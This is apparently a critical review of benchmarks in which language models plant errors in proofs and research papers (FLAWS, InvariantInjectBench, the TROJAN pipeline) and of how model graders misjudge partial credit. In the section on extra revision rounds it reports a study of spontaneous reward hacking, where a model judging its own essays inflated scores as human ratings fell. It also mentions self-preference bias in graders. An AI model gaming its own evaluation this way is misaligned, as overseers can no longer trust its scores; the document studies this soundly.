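| Gödel-Prover-V2-32B (prover) | 8 | 28 | 46 | 18 | 22 | 24.4 |

Claude Opus 4.5 averages 56.0% in this table, below its published 59.8%. Five other commercial models show the same kind of gap, and for all six, dividing the number of correct answers by 234 instead of 250 gives the published figure. It seems that 16 pairs are missing from the totals for these models but not for the open ones. Counting all 250 pairs for every model cuts Claude's lead over Selene from about 15 points to about 12.

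With 50 pairs per strategy, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the small differences in the table mean little. But CompassJudger-14B rejected every Python script and only one of the 50 verbose proofs, so a high score on the easy strategy doesn't imply a high score on the hard one. The commercial models did surprisingly badly on Python, scoring between 30% and 72% in the table, although the paper's text reports 94% or more for most of them. Perhaps they gave the scripts credit for reaching the right answer, but the team doesn't examine this.

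Claude Opus 4.5, which ranked first, also wrote the flawed versions. This could raise its score if it recognises patterns in its own writing, or lower it if it overlooks the same things when grading as when writing. A second set of flaws written by another model would help to separate these effects.

The proof-writing models did worst. Ulusan and colleagues suggest that these models train on correct proofs and never learn to find mistakes. That is plausible, but some may just be bad at following grading instructions. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B chose the correct proof 94.9% of the time when that proof came first and 9.8% when it came second, so it was picking the first proof almost regardless of content.

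### A measured yield

The FormalRewardBench paper gives no rejection counts, so it can't show how often a model succeeds in planting the requested error. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) give such a figure in *EXVERUS* for proofs about computer programs. They work with Verus, a tool that checks whether a Rust program does what its specification says. Many of these proofs depend on loop invariants, statements that must hold before a loop starts and after every pass.

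One example is a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to n. It keeps a counter i and a running total, and its two loop invariants are that the total equals i(i + 1)/2 and that i ≤ n. The loop stops when i ≥ n. Together with i ≤ n, that gives i = n, so the final total is n(n + 1)/2.

To build InvariantInjectBench, Yang and colleagues took 142 tasks and asked a model to spoil an invariant in each by making it too strong, making it too weak or removing it. That made 426 attempts. An attempt had to pass three filters:

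- Verus must reject the proof because the verification fails, and not because the code doesn't compile.
- At least one of the reported errors must be of the type that the prompt was meant to cause.
- The proof must differ from the correct one in exactly one invariant.

The summing program shows what the second filter adds. Strengthening i ≤ n to i < n makes the invariant false before the loop starts when n is 0, which is the type of error that strengthening should cause. Removing i ≤ n also breaks the proof, because Verus can no longer conclude that i = n when the loop ends. The filter would still discard this attempt, because the error appears in the final result, while the removal prompt was meant to produce an invariant that fails at the end of a pass. If the proof had also listed i ≥ 0, removing that line would not have broken it, because i is a natural number.

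Of the 426 attempts, 187 (44%) passed. The paper doesn't report how many failed at each filter, so the rest can't all be counted as harmless changes. Some were probably real errors of the wrong type, or edits to more than one line. The 44% measures how often the model followed a precise instruction.

The benchmark was designed to test a system that repairs proofs, not to test graders. Yang and colleagues had also looked for natural errors in the intermediate attempts of an earlier proof-writing system but found few they could use.

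### Errors in research papers

Because no program can check a whole research paper, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, had language models plant the errors and do nearly all the checking. They started with 623 papers accepted at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. To insert errors, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each listed a paper's main claims, then altered the text to undermine one claim at a time and explained the change.

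A fresh copy of the same model then checked that the new text introduced an error, didn't announce it and didn't just point to a weakness the paper already had. Another copy judged whether the error was too easy to find. A third was told that someone had tried to break a claim in the altered paper, and it tried to find the error. The team discarded errors that this copy found, as well as altered papers that wouldn't compile into a PDF.

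| Stage | Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors | GPT-5's errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| Passed the validity check | 4,008 | 9,105 |
| Passed the difficulty checks | 1,560 | 632 |
| In a paper that compiled | 1,287 (32%) | 468 (5%) |

The final benchmark contains 713 errors, one per paper from each model's set. The difficulty checks removed almost all the errors that were discarded. GPT-5 rated as easy, or later found, about 93% of its own valid errors, so a model working in one pass mostly produces errors that it can catch itself.

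One of the surviving errors is in a paper about reviewers who collude to get assigned each other's submissions. In the original, a reviewer's bid for a paper doubles their matching score. Gemini made the bid add 0.1 instead. For a typical pair, a bid now raises the score from 0.26 to only 0.36, rather than to 0.52. According to Gemini's explanation, colluders could no longer achieve the success the paper reports.

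That may be true, but a reader would have to rerun the experiment to be sure. The altered formula is wrong mainly because it isn't the one that produced the results. Adding 0.1 is a reasonable way to reward a bid, so a reader who didn't know the original formula would have little reason to object.

Xi and colleagues then asked five models to read the PDFs and return up to ten passages containing serious errors, worst first. A model got credit if any of its passages matched a known location of the planted error. The table shows how often a match appeared within the first one, three and ten passages.

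| Model | First passage | First three | First ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% |

The wide gaps in the last column partly reflect how many passages each model returned. GPT-5 averaged more than eight and Gemini fewer than four, so GPT-5 had more chances to be right. With three passages each, the gaps are much smaller.

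GPT-5's 39.1% detection rate also combines two tests. It found 44.0% of Gemini's errors but only 30.9% of its own, which it had already missed once. All the models did worse on GPT-5's errors than on Gemini's, perhaps because GPT-5 writes subtler errors or because its difficulty checks were stricter.

The scoring can also give a model credit for the wrong reason, because it depends only on which passage the model flags, not on the model's explanation. The list of correct locations includes passages that the error affects indirectly. In the collusion paper, these include several statements of the main results, so a model that flagged those results for an unrelated reason would still count as having found the changed formula. But a model that found a genuine mistake in the original paper would get no credit for it.

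These results date from November 2025. Newer models may do considerably better, but there seems to be no published rerun.

### Checking by Lean and checking by a model

If a model plants a harmless change because it gets the mathematics wrong, a second copy of that model may well make the same mistake when checking it. Lean and Verus don't have this weakness. Suppose that 20 out of 100 planted errors are harmless. An independent checker that catches 90% of those and passes every real error leaves 2 harmless ones among 82, or about 2%. If shared mistakes lower that rate to 30%, the checker leaves 14 among 94, or about 15%.

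Difficulty checks like the one used for FLAWS can increase the share of planted errors that are actually harmless. The model has nothing to find in a harmless change, so the change tends to survive the check, while most real errors are removed. If 50 of the 9,105 GPT-5 errors that passed the validity check were harmless, and all 50 survived, their share would rise from about 0.5% to 8% of the remaining 632. The similar filter used for Python650 was safer because every bug had already made a program fail a test.

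Xi and colleagues had machine learning researchers check a sample of 58 final errors, with two researchers per error, and 57 were valid. This is good evidence that most of the labels are right, and it suggests that the validity check, which passed 99% of the errors, did not let many invalid ones through. But the sample is small. The one invalid error was among the 29 by GPT-5, and one in 29 is statistically compatible with a true rate of invalid errors as high as about 18%.

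Lean and Verus show definitively whether a formal proof fails, but a proof can fail for reasons that have little to do with the mathematics. In the example of a minimal change, Lean rejects the proof because the two inequalities are in the wrong order. In prose, "b < c and a < b, so a < c" is a valid argument, and a grader would be right to accept it.

A rejection can also depend on the software version. Yang and colleagues found that four of the 150 tasks in an existing Verus benchmark no longer passed because Verus had changed. They also reran an earlier proof-writing system on newer software, and its success rate fell from 75.3% to 52.7%. Part of the drop came from prompts tailored to the old error messages, but the newer Verus also rejected some proofs that the older version had accepted. A benchmark of this kind therefore needs to record the version that rejected its flawed proofs, and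 its correct proofs have to pass under that version.

None of these checks sets a target grade, so someone would still have to compare each flawed proof with a marking scheme before one-pass errors could be used to test partial credit.

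## Repeated self-critique: how the TROJAN pipeline works

Unlike the one-pass methods, TROJAN sets a target grade for each flawed proof. Ospanov and colleagues built it to automate the backward construction they had done by hand for Trojan-Bench(H). A language model writes the flawed proof, marks it against the scheme, and revises it until the marks match the target.

### The loop

The pipeline takes a problem, a reference solution, a marking scheme and a score profile. For every problem, it also uses the same human-written flawed proof as a worked example. It returns a flawed proof with notes that explain each lost point. One model handles all three prompts, here called INJECT, CRITIQUE and REFINE.

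```
draft  = INJECT(problem, reference, scheme, profile, example)
streak = 0

repeat up to max_rounds times:
    report = CRITIQUE(problem, reference, scheme, profile, draft)
    if every item earns exactly its target score:
        streak = streak + 1
        if streak == acceptances_needed:
            return draft
    else:
        streak = 0
        draft = REFINE(problem, reference, scheme, profile,
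                       draft, report)
```

The model is Claude Opus 4.6 in its thinking mode. Ospanov and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choice is, to 0.7 for writing and revising. They lowered it to 0.3 for the critic so that its marks would vary less between readings. They chose a limit of five rounds and required two acceptances in a row.

On the most natural reading of the paper, an accepted draft goes back to the critic unchanged, so the second acceptance is a second check of the same text. This could help a lot if the critic's errors were independent. For example, if the critic wrongly accepted 10% of the drafts that don't fit their profile, five rounds of bad drafts would have a 41% chance of at least one wrong acceptance but only about a 4% chance of two in a row. But the same model reads the same text twice at a low temperature, so if it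 misunderstands a step the first time, it will probably misunderstand it again.

The loop needs a limit because some profiles are impossible, such as one that takes away the √2 proof's points for lowest terms but keeps the point for the contradiction. Each revision that fixed one of these items would spoil the other, and the critic would keep rejecting the draft. Ospanov and colleagues don't describe a check for impossible profiles or say what happens to a draft that the critic still rejects in the last round. If they keep such drafts, some proofs in the finished set have labels that failed the critic's check. If they discard them, the set will have too few proofs with the profiles that are hard for the model to match.

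### What the prompts ask for

The injection prompt asks for a complete proof that could pass for the work of a competent student who rushed or overlooked something. Where the profile gives full marks, the model may copy the reference solution or paraphrase it closely. Where the profile takes points away, the size of the error depends on the share of the item's points that the proof should lose:

- Losing 1 point of 3 calls for a small gap, such as an off-by-one index or an unchecked edge case.
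- Losing 2 of 3 calls for a serious gap, such as a crucial step that the student skips.
- Losing all the points calls for a fundamental flaw, such as a missing argument or a theorem whose conditions don't hold.

Because the scale works by shares of an item's points, a 1-point item and a 3-point item both drop to zero only for a fundamental flaw. The flaw in the worked example is much milder. The 6-point proof of USAMO 2025 Problem 1 from Trojan-Bench(H) omits the remark about the number of digits.

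The same prompt also tells the model not to copy the whole reference solution and simply delete lines from it, yet that example is the reference solution with one sentence deleted. Language models tend to imitate the examples they receive, so this one may steer Claude towards omissions. Ospanov and colleagues publish counts of error types only for the handmade set, so it is unclear whether this happened.

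The critic model receives a prompt that identifies the proof as synthetic and includes the target profile. The critic awards points item by item, using the reference solution to judge correctness, and marks an item as aligned only if its points equal the target. If the draft earns too many points, the critic must name a correct part to break and suggest a believable mistake. If it earns too few, the critic must explain what to repair. The critic also checks whether the proof reads like one student's work or a patchwork, but it may not object to passages that resemble the reference solution.

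Under the refinement prompt, the model should make the smallest edits that would fix the mismatched items and leave the other items almost untouched, since rewriting a correct passage could introduce an unplanned error.

Both writing prompts end with an instruction to include notes that name each planted error and justify the deduction. The critique prompt has a single slot for the candidate solution, and it isn't clear whether Ospanov and colleagues remove the notes before filling it. If the notes stay in, the critic has an explanation of each error before it sets the deduction for that error.

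### One round on the proof about √2

Suppose the profile for the √2 proof is 2 points for lowest terms, 0 for showing that p is even, 2 for showing that q is even and 1 for the contradiction, for a target grade of 5. The following drafts are invented for illustration and are not TROJAN output. The model might begin with this:

> Suppose √2 = p/q in lowest terms. Then p² = 2q², so 2 divides p². Any divisor of a square also divides its root, so p is even. Let p = 2r. Then q² = 2r², and q is even for the same reason. So 2 divides both p and q, which is a contradiction.

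The planted error is the false rule about divisors. A strict critic also gives 0 for the q step, which relies on the same rule, so the draft scores 3 instead of 5. In its report, the critic marks the q item as misaligned and recommends giving that step its own valid reason.

The reviser then makes one edit, replacing "for the same reason" with "because the square of an odd number is odd". The critic reads the new draft and finds that all four items match.

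| Item | Target | First draft | Revised draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest terms | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| p even | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| q even | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Contradiction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 5 |

After one more acceptance, the pipeline returns the proof with the label 5. It has called the model five times: once to write, once to revise and three times to criticise.

The revision made the label more accurate but the proof stranger. A student who knew that odd squares are odd would probably have used that fact for p as well. The correct reason now appears two lines below the false one, so a grader is more likely to notice the difference. A lenient marker might even give a point for the p step because the missing argument appears later. The critic may well point out that the two steps don't fit together, but alignment depends only on the scores, so nothing triggers another revision once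 all four match.

### What the critic optimises

The critic predicts the score that a careful grader would give using the marking scheme. Ospanov and colleagues call the proofs adversarial, and the prompts include instructions to make the errors believable, but no step in the loop tests whether a grader that hasn't been warned about the error would miss it.

The loop may even remove subtle errors. If Claude plants a flaw that it then fails to detect as the critic, it awards full marks for that item, and its feedback is that the error is too mild or absent and should be bigger. Only errors that the critic detects survive. By contrast, the difficulty filter used for FLAWS, the research-paper benchmark, discarded errors that the model could find. TROJAN's critic is given the target profile, which shows it where to look, so the loop may still keep some errors that a grader without the profile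 would miss.

The graders' results are consistent with this, although the difference is small. On average, the models' grades agreed less with the labels on the 48 handmade proofs than on the 48 TROJAN proofs of the same USAMO 2025 problems, with QWK 0.07 lower and RMSE 0.12 points higher.

Showing the critic the target also has a drawback. The prompt asks it to grade independently, but a model that has been given the intended score can find reasons to agree with it. In another experiment by Ospanov and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the best case for each possible grade of one flawed proof and then rated those cases. It gave top ratings both to a case for 7, which treated an algebra mistake as a writing slip, and to a case for 5, which treated the same mistake as a real gap. Experts had given the proof a 5. If TROJAN's critic is equally flexible, it could accept the same draft whether it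 was labelled 5 or 7. Hiding the target from the critic and having a program compare the two sets of scores would remove this problem.

As with FLAWS, the writer and the critic are the same model and may share blind spots. Ospanov and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.6 out of the graders they tested because models tend to favour their own output, a bias that could also affect the critic in the pipeline.

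*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, reports that language models mostly fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and can make their answers worse. Unaided checking still helps somewhat when the model checks a draft against explicit requirements. TROJAN falls between these two cases. Its marking scheme is explicit, and the reference solution lets the critic compare arguments without solving the problem. But deciding whether a damaged argument deserves 1 point or 2 still takes judgment, and no program can settle that the way Lean rejects a faulty formal proof.

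### The 200 proofs

Ospanov and colleagues used TROJAN to build Trojan-Bench(S), which contains 200 flawed proofs of problems from USAMO 2025, USAMO 2026, IMO 2025 and IMC 2025 (a competition for university students). The problems, reference solutions and marking schemes came from MathArena. Of the 200 proofs, 48 are for USAMO 2025 problems, the same number as in the handmade set.

The label on each proof is its target grade. The dataset's documentation is inconsistent about this, since one entry describes the grades as assigned by experts and another as assigned only by the language model. The second description fits the rest of the paper. A grader that disagrees with a label in Trojan-Bench(S) may therefore be correct, if the pipeline produced a proof that doesn't merit its target grade.

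The method takes less work than writing proofs by hand. With a limit of five rounds, each proof takes at least three calls to the model, one to write it and two to accept it, and at most eleven, if the critic rejects every draft and the model revises each time. If the team discarded nothing, 200 proofs needed between 600 and 2,200 calls.

To see how much the choice of model matters, Ospanov and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is smaller and less capable. They trained two small graders, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, on the proofs from each generator and compared how well the trained graders agreed with the true grades, but didn't have experts grade DeepSeek's proofs. The table gives the agreement, measured by QWK.

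| Training data | 9B, Full | 9B, Blind | 27B, Full | 27B, Blind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.36 | −0.11 |
| Proofs by Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Proofs by DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.06 |

In the Full setting, Claude's proofs seem to make better training material, but the comparison may not be fair. According to the paper, the comparison leaves out the USAMO 2025 proofs so that the graders can't benefit from having seen those problems in training. Yet the figures for Claude are the same as those in the paper's main results, which came from training on all four competitions.

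A separate run with the 9B grader excluded USAMO 2025. With Claude's proofs, that grader reached a QWK of 0.23 in the Full setting, the same as with DeepSeek's, and 0.08 in the Blind setting. Claude's apparent advantage with the 9B grader may therefore come entirely from familiar problems. The paper reports no such run for the 27B grader.

If a cheaper model does produce equally useful proofs, the method would be more practical. But the result is weak evidence that the labels are valid, because a grader can learn something from a set in which many labels are a point or two off. Only expert grading would show whether DeepSeek's proofs match their target grades as often as Claude's do.

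### Choosing the number of rounds

Ospanov and colleagues chose their settings by trying 13 combinations of round limit and required acceptances. For each combination, experts graded ten finished proofs, and the team compared the experts' grades with the target grades. The table shows the QWK for each setting, followed in brackets by the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of grades over the ten proofs, calculated from the published RMSE.

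| Round limit | One acceptance | Two in a row | Three in a row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.58 (20) | – | – |
| 3 | 0.58 (16) | 0.83 (8) | 0.78 (11) |
| 5 | 0.76 (9) | 0.88 (5) | 0.82 (8) |
| 7 | 0.69 (15) | 0.68 (13) | 0.72 (18) |
| 9 | 0.57 (15) | 0.74 (13) | 0.62 (17) |

The best QWK is 0.884, with five rounds and two acceptances, a setting the paper calls the global optimum. With nine rounds, QWK falls to between 0.57 and 0.74. At face value, more rounds of self-critique help up to a point and then make the results worse.

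Ten proofs per setting are too few to support that conclusion. The best setting has a total of 5 and the next best have 8. A single proof that missed its target by two points instead of one would account for the difference, because its squared gap would rise from 1 to 4. The increase from 5 to 13 when the limit goes from five rounds to nine could likewise come from one proof that missed by three points instead of one.

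QWK adds some noise because it also depends on how much the grades in each batch of ten happen to vary. With one required acceptance, the seven-round and nine-round settings have the same total of 15, but their QWKs are 0.69 and 0.57.

The best setting was picked from 13, and chance alone could have produced the whole range of their totals. The totals run from 5 to 20 and average about 13. If all the settings were equally good and the gaps between target and expert grades roughly followed a bell curve, the luckiest of 13 batches would typically have a total of about 5 and the unluckiest about 23.

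A later audit also suggests that luck helped the winning setting. When experts graded 50 proofs from Trojan-Bench(S), the QWK was 0.78 and the RMSE was 1.20. That RMSE corresponds to a total squared error of about 14 for every ten proofs, nearly three times the winning setting's total and close to the totals for seven and nine rounds. Luck would explain the drop in accuracy, but the audit may also have covered harder problems.

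The best argument for a real effect is that five rounds did better than three, seven or nine in all three columns. If the round limit made no difference and the columns were independent, the same limit would come first in all three about one time in 16. That is reason to repeat the experiment with more proofs, but hardly enough to show that five rounds is best.

### Why more rounds might hurt

Ospanov and colleagues don't explain why the results got worse after five rounds, and the decline may not be real. The loop stops once the critic accepts a proof, so raising the limit from five rounds to nine affects only the proofs that the critic was still rejecting after five. If the decline is real, any explanation has to involve those proofs, and what follows is conjecture about them.

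They may be the hard cases. If the team discards drafts that never pass, a low limit removes the problems and profiles that the model can't handle, and the ten proofs that reach the experts come from easy cases. A higher limit gives the hard cases more chances to pass, including by mistake. The extra rounds would then let weaker proofs into the sample without making any proof worse.

Repeated editing could also introduce errors that the critic misses. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of techniques for improving model-written code, describes an experiment in which GPT-4o repeatedly revised ten secure programs to improve them. After five rounds, critical security vulnerabilities had risen by 37.6%. Those rounds had no specific target, whereas TROJAN's revisions respond to a list of mismatches and should be small. Still, the reviser could break a correct step while adjusting another,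 and if the critic missed the new error, the proof's label would leave it out.

The writer may also learn to please the critic. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one model act as both author and judge of college application essays over five rounds of editing. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores stayed high in the last round while human scores fell. The effect was weaker with GPT-4.

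This explanation is less likely for TROJAN because its critic sees only the current draft. In that experiment, the inflated scores came from a judge that could see earlier drafts. When the same model scored one essay at a time without that history, its scores stayed close to the human ones. A writer that increasingly fitted its proofs to the critic's weaknesses would probably also push the grades in one direction, but the average gaps between target and expert grades in the nine-round settings were −0.3, 0.1 and 0.7 points.

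The reviser might also fail to act on good advice. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 19 models on tasks that a program could check, such as writing a text with an exact number of words. After each attempt, the program listed every remaining mistake, and the model had up to eight revisions. Average success ranged from 17.4% to 99.8%. When models failed, they often repeated an earlier draft word for word. TROJAN could get stuck in a similar cycle, with one revision making an error too severe and the next making it too mild.

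But the strongest models in that study almost always succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 99.8%, and Claude Opus 5, a later model in the same family as TROJAN's generator, averaged 99.0%. Counting words is much easier than damaging a proof by exactly 2 points, so these results don't show that Claude Opus 4.6 can do the latter. They do suggest that a strong model can usually follow correct feedback, which makes the critic's accuracy the more likely weak point.

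A critic that makes mistakes can also do harm by rejecting good drafts. If it wrongly rejects a well-calibrated draft 10% of the time, independently at each reading, the risk of an unnecessary revision is 10% when one acceptance is required, 19% when two are required and 27% when three are. This might be why requiring three acceptances did worse than requiring two at every round limit, as measured by the total squared gaps, although a stricter test ought to produce better labels. With so few proofs, the difference may also be due to chance.

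Research on self-revision in general doesn't settle whether later rounds are worthwhile. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) had models revise their answers up to five times and found almost no gain after the first revision. It recommends using the extra computation for independent attempts or outside checks. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) found that an explicit critique stage helped in most settings, raising Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a set of olympiad problems from 44.9% to 47.2%, for example. In that study, later rounds continued to fix wrong answers while making few correct ones wrong. Both studies measured whether answers became more correct, whereas TROJAN's reviser has to leave a proof wrong by a set amount, so their results may not apply to it.

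The ablation also doesn't compare revising one draft for five rounds with writing several flawed proofs from scratch and keeping one that the critic accepts twice. Writing separate proofs would use a similar number of calls and avoid any damage from repeated editing. Experts could test the effect of extra rounds by grading every draft from the same set of runs without knowing which round it came from. This would show whether proofs get worse as the model revises them or whether the ones that need many rounds were poor from the start.

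## What graders miss and how they misjudge partial credit

A grader can give a flawed proof too many points because it misses the error, or because it finds the error but deducts too little. A better understanding of the mathematics would help with missed errors, while clearer grading rules may be enough to fix how many points it deducts. The score alone doesn't show which mistake the grader made, so its written comments matter too.

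### Scores on the 48 handmade proofs

Ospanov and colleagues tested 16 models on Trojan-Bench(H). They counted a model's thinking and non-thinking modes as separate graders, which makes 20 graders. All 20 marked the proofs in the Full setting, and 14 also marked them in the Blind setting, with up to 16 independent attempts per proof. The table gives the average result of a single attempt for 12 of those 14.

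| Grader | QWK, Full | QWK, Blind | Bias, Full | Bias, Blind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (thinking) | 0.63 | 0.40 | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (thinking) | 0.61 | 0.46 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.57 | 0.34 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.44 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (thinking) | 0.51 | 0.50 | +1.2 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.47 | 0.37 | +1.4 | +1.6 |
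| GPT-5 mini | 0.42 | 0.46 | +1.5 | −0.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (non-thinking) | 0.29 | 0.05 | +2.1 | −2.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.29 | 0.45 | +1.9 | −0.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.37 | +1.9 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.08 | 0.18 | +2.9 | +1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.04 | +3.1 | +0.8 |

The best grader in the Full setting reached a QWK of 0.63, compared with 0.76 between the two experts. In the Blind setting, no grader averaged more than 0.50 on a single attempt. Averaging 16 attempts raised the highest Blind score only to 0.53, reached by GPT-5 mini.

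QWK understates the gap between graders and experts. The two experts' grades differed from each other by an RMSE of 1.09 points, while DeepSeek V4 Flash's grades differed from the experts' agreed grades by 2.11, so its mean squared error was nearly four times as large. The true gap is probably even larger, because a grade that two experts have agreed on should be less noisy than one expert's initial grade.

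With only 48 proofs, a correlation of about 0.65 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.45 to 0.8, and QWK is unlikely to be more precise. The order of the top few graders therefore means little, although the gap between them and GPT-4o is too large to be due to chance. The true uncertainty is larger because the proofs are flawed copies of only six reference solutions.

Those six problems have also been public since 2025, and graders that saw the solutions in training would have an advantage, especially in the Blind setting. All the graders date from April 2026 or earlier, and newer models have replaced them. The results are therefore better evidence of the kinds of mistakes graders make than of how well current models grade.

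### Generous with a marking scheme, harsher without one

In the Full setting, most graders gave too many points. GPT-4o's excess was 3.1 points, about the same as if it had given every proof a 7. Only the thinking mode of DeepSeek V4 Flash was clearly too harsh.

The excess points went mostly to bad proofs. Gemini 3 Pro graded the perfect proofs correctly but gave an average of 2.6 points to proofs that deserved 0. This raised its average grade and narrowed the gap between bad proofs and perfect ones.

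In the Blind setting, ten of the 14 graders went from too generous to too harsh, and the average bias across all 14 fell from +1.5 to −0.5 when each grader's 16 attempts were combined by majority vote. The size of the change is uncertain for some graders. Claude's Blind bias, for example, is −0.6 averaged over single attempts but −0.1 by majority vote.

The paper's tables and its definition of bias show that graders with the marking scheme are more lenient than the experts. On these proofs, graders seem to treat the scheme as a list of things to reward. An appendix to the paper contradicts the tables by describing these graders as stricter than the experts, and it concludes that the scheme works like a list of penalties.

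The graders' harshness without a scheme may be specific to this set of proofs. On Trojan-Bench(S), the 200 proofs from the TROJAN pipeline, GPT-5's bias in the Blind setting was +0.6 instead of −0.6, and Kimi K2.5's was +0.9 instead of −1.0. Only one of the eight graders tested there changed from generous to harsh. But the labels on those proofs are target grades, and experts haven't checked most of them, so it isn't clear which set shows the graders' bias more accurately.

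Graders show yet another pattern on natural errors. Ma and colleagues tested six graders on ProofBench, their set of 435 proofs that three models wrote for 145 competition problems. All six graded more generously without the reference solution and marking scheme than with them. Three of these graders also graded Trojan-Bench(H), and the table compares their bias on the two sets.

| Grader | Natural errors, both documents | Planted errors, both documents | Natural errors, neither | Planted errors, neither |
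| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | +0.3 | +1.0 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.6 | +1.1 to +1.2 | +1.5 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | +1.8 | +3.1 | +2.6 | +0.8 |

The mix of good and bad proofs could explain much of the difference when graders have neither document. Ma and colleagues found that o3 without the documents gave about 1.7 points too many to proofs worth 0 to 2, and about 0.8 points less to proofs worth 5 to 7 than it did with the documents. A grader that pulls grades towards the middle looks generous on a set of weak proofs and harsh on a set of strong ones. The average grade in ProofBench ranges from 1.26 to 3.09 across competitions. The average on Trojan-Bench(H) must be about 4, since giving every proof a 7 is about 3 points too high on average.

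With both documents, all three graders were more generous on the planted errors than on ProofBench. This is more surprising because weak proofs leave more room for excess points, which should have made the graders more generous on ProofBench. A likely reason is that the handmade proofs repeat most of the reference solution and so match the marking scheme closely, whereas a model's failed attempt often takes a different approach. This explanation is a guess, because the two studies also used different prompts, marking schemes and annotators.

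### When extra information makes grades worse

In the first table, the graders GPT-5 mini, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-27B agreed better with the experts when they were given less information. Ospanov and colleagues examine the first three, which they describe as smaller models, and argue that the marking scheme changes the task.

In the Blind setting, the grader gives the whole proof one score, so a fatal flaw near the start can lower the entire grade. In the Full setting, it scores each item in the grading scheme separately. Each item describes part of a correct proof, such as applying Hall's theorem, and a flawed copy of that proof contains all the expected words. A weaker grader may match the words without checking the argument. The prompt may also lead it to start from each item's maximum and take off a little, when the right score is 0.

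Kimi K2.5's grading of one solution to the cupcake problem is an extreme example. The experts gave the solution 0 points. In the Blind setting, Kimi listed six major issues, starting with the construction of the graph, and gave the solution 0.69 points on average. In the Full setting, it described the same construction as "a viable reformulation" and awarded 7 points in all 16 attempts.

GPT-5 mini gave conflicting assessments of one inequality in a solution to Problem 3 that was worth 1 point. Without the scheme, it assessed the inequality as asserted "without clear derivation". With the scheme, it assessed the same step as "clear and valid" and again gave full marks every time. Ospanov and colleagues picked the cases with the largest gaps, two for each of the three models, so these examples don't show how often such misgrading happens.

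The correlations suggest that generous grading accounts for most of the drop in QWK. GPT-5 mini's correlation with the experts was 0.52 with the scheme and 0.46 without it. With the scheme, it was better at telling strong proofs from weak ones, but its QWK fell because it added about a point and a half to the average grade. Kimi's correlation hardly changed, at 0.41 with the scheme and 0.43 without.

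Model size doesn't fully explain which models are affected. In the Full setting, DeepSeek V3.2 without thinking was as poor as Kimi, but removing the scheme made it much worse, with a QWK of 0.05. Its grades went from two points too generous to almost three points too harsh.

The default prompt could also easily pull grades upward, because it presents the reference solution as an example of a graded proof, presumably with full marks, just before the grader sees a flawed near-copy of it. But when the team tried two prompts without a graded example on four of the graders, the three that were too generous were no stricter, and only DeepSeek V4 Flash, which was already too harsh, became harsher. On a single attempt, Gemini 3 Pro's bias was +1.4 with the default prompt and +1.6 and +1.8 with the others. Kimi's was +2.2 with the default prompt and +2.1 and +2.9 with the others.

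Ospanov and colleagues always supplied the reference solution and the marking scheme together, so their results can't show which of the two causes the trouble. Ma and colleagues also tested them separately. Adding the reference solution to the scheme raised each of the six graders' average grade by 0.3 to 0.8 points. It made five of them less accurate, some only slightly. Only o3, the strongest grader in that study, was more accurate with both than with the scheme alone.

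This fits the idea that weaker graders give credit for resemblance to the reference solution, but the reference solution doesn't always raise grades. Without a marking scheme, all six graders were stricter when they had the reference solution. Perhaps a grader with nothing else to compare against uses it to see how much a weak attempt is missing.

### Missing an error and misjudging its cost

Kimi seems to have missed the error in the cupcake solution in the Full setting, where it gave full marks and its comments raised no objection. But it had found the error in the Blind setting, so a missed error doesn't prove that the mathematics was too hard for the grader. The models in ProofGrid were similarly inconsistent when they rejected inferences they had used in their own proofs.

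GPT-5 mini made a different mistake on a cupcake solution that was also worth 0. It identified an error but didn't follow the consequences through the rest of the proof. In the Full setting, it gave no points for the graph definition because the solution defined the wrong graph. It then gave partial credit for applying Hall's theorem and for the final reduction, while noting that both relied on the faulty definition. Its average grade was 5.6. Gemini 3 Pro made much the same mistake on a cupcake solution worth 0, and its majority grade was 6.

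The experts' grade of 0 is easy to defend, because applying Hall's theorem to the wrong graph proves nothing about the cupcakes. But the graders may not have been told to deduct so much. Ospanov and colleagues themselves chose the heavier penalties for foundational errors. If the 2025 marking scheme doesn't include these penalties and gives 1 point for defining the graph, a grader that adds up the items as written would give 6, as Gemini did. Part of the measured error could then come from a missing instruction.

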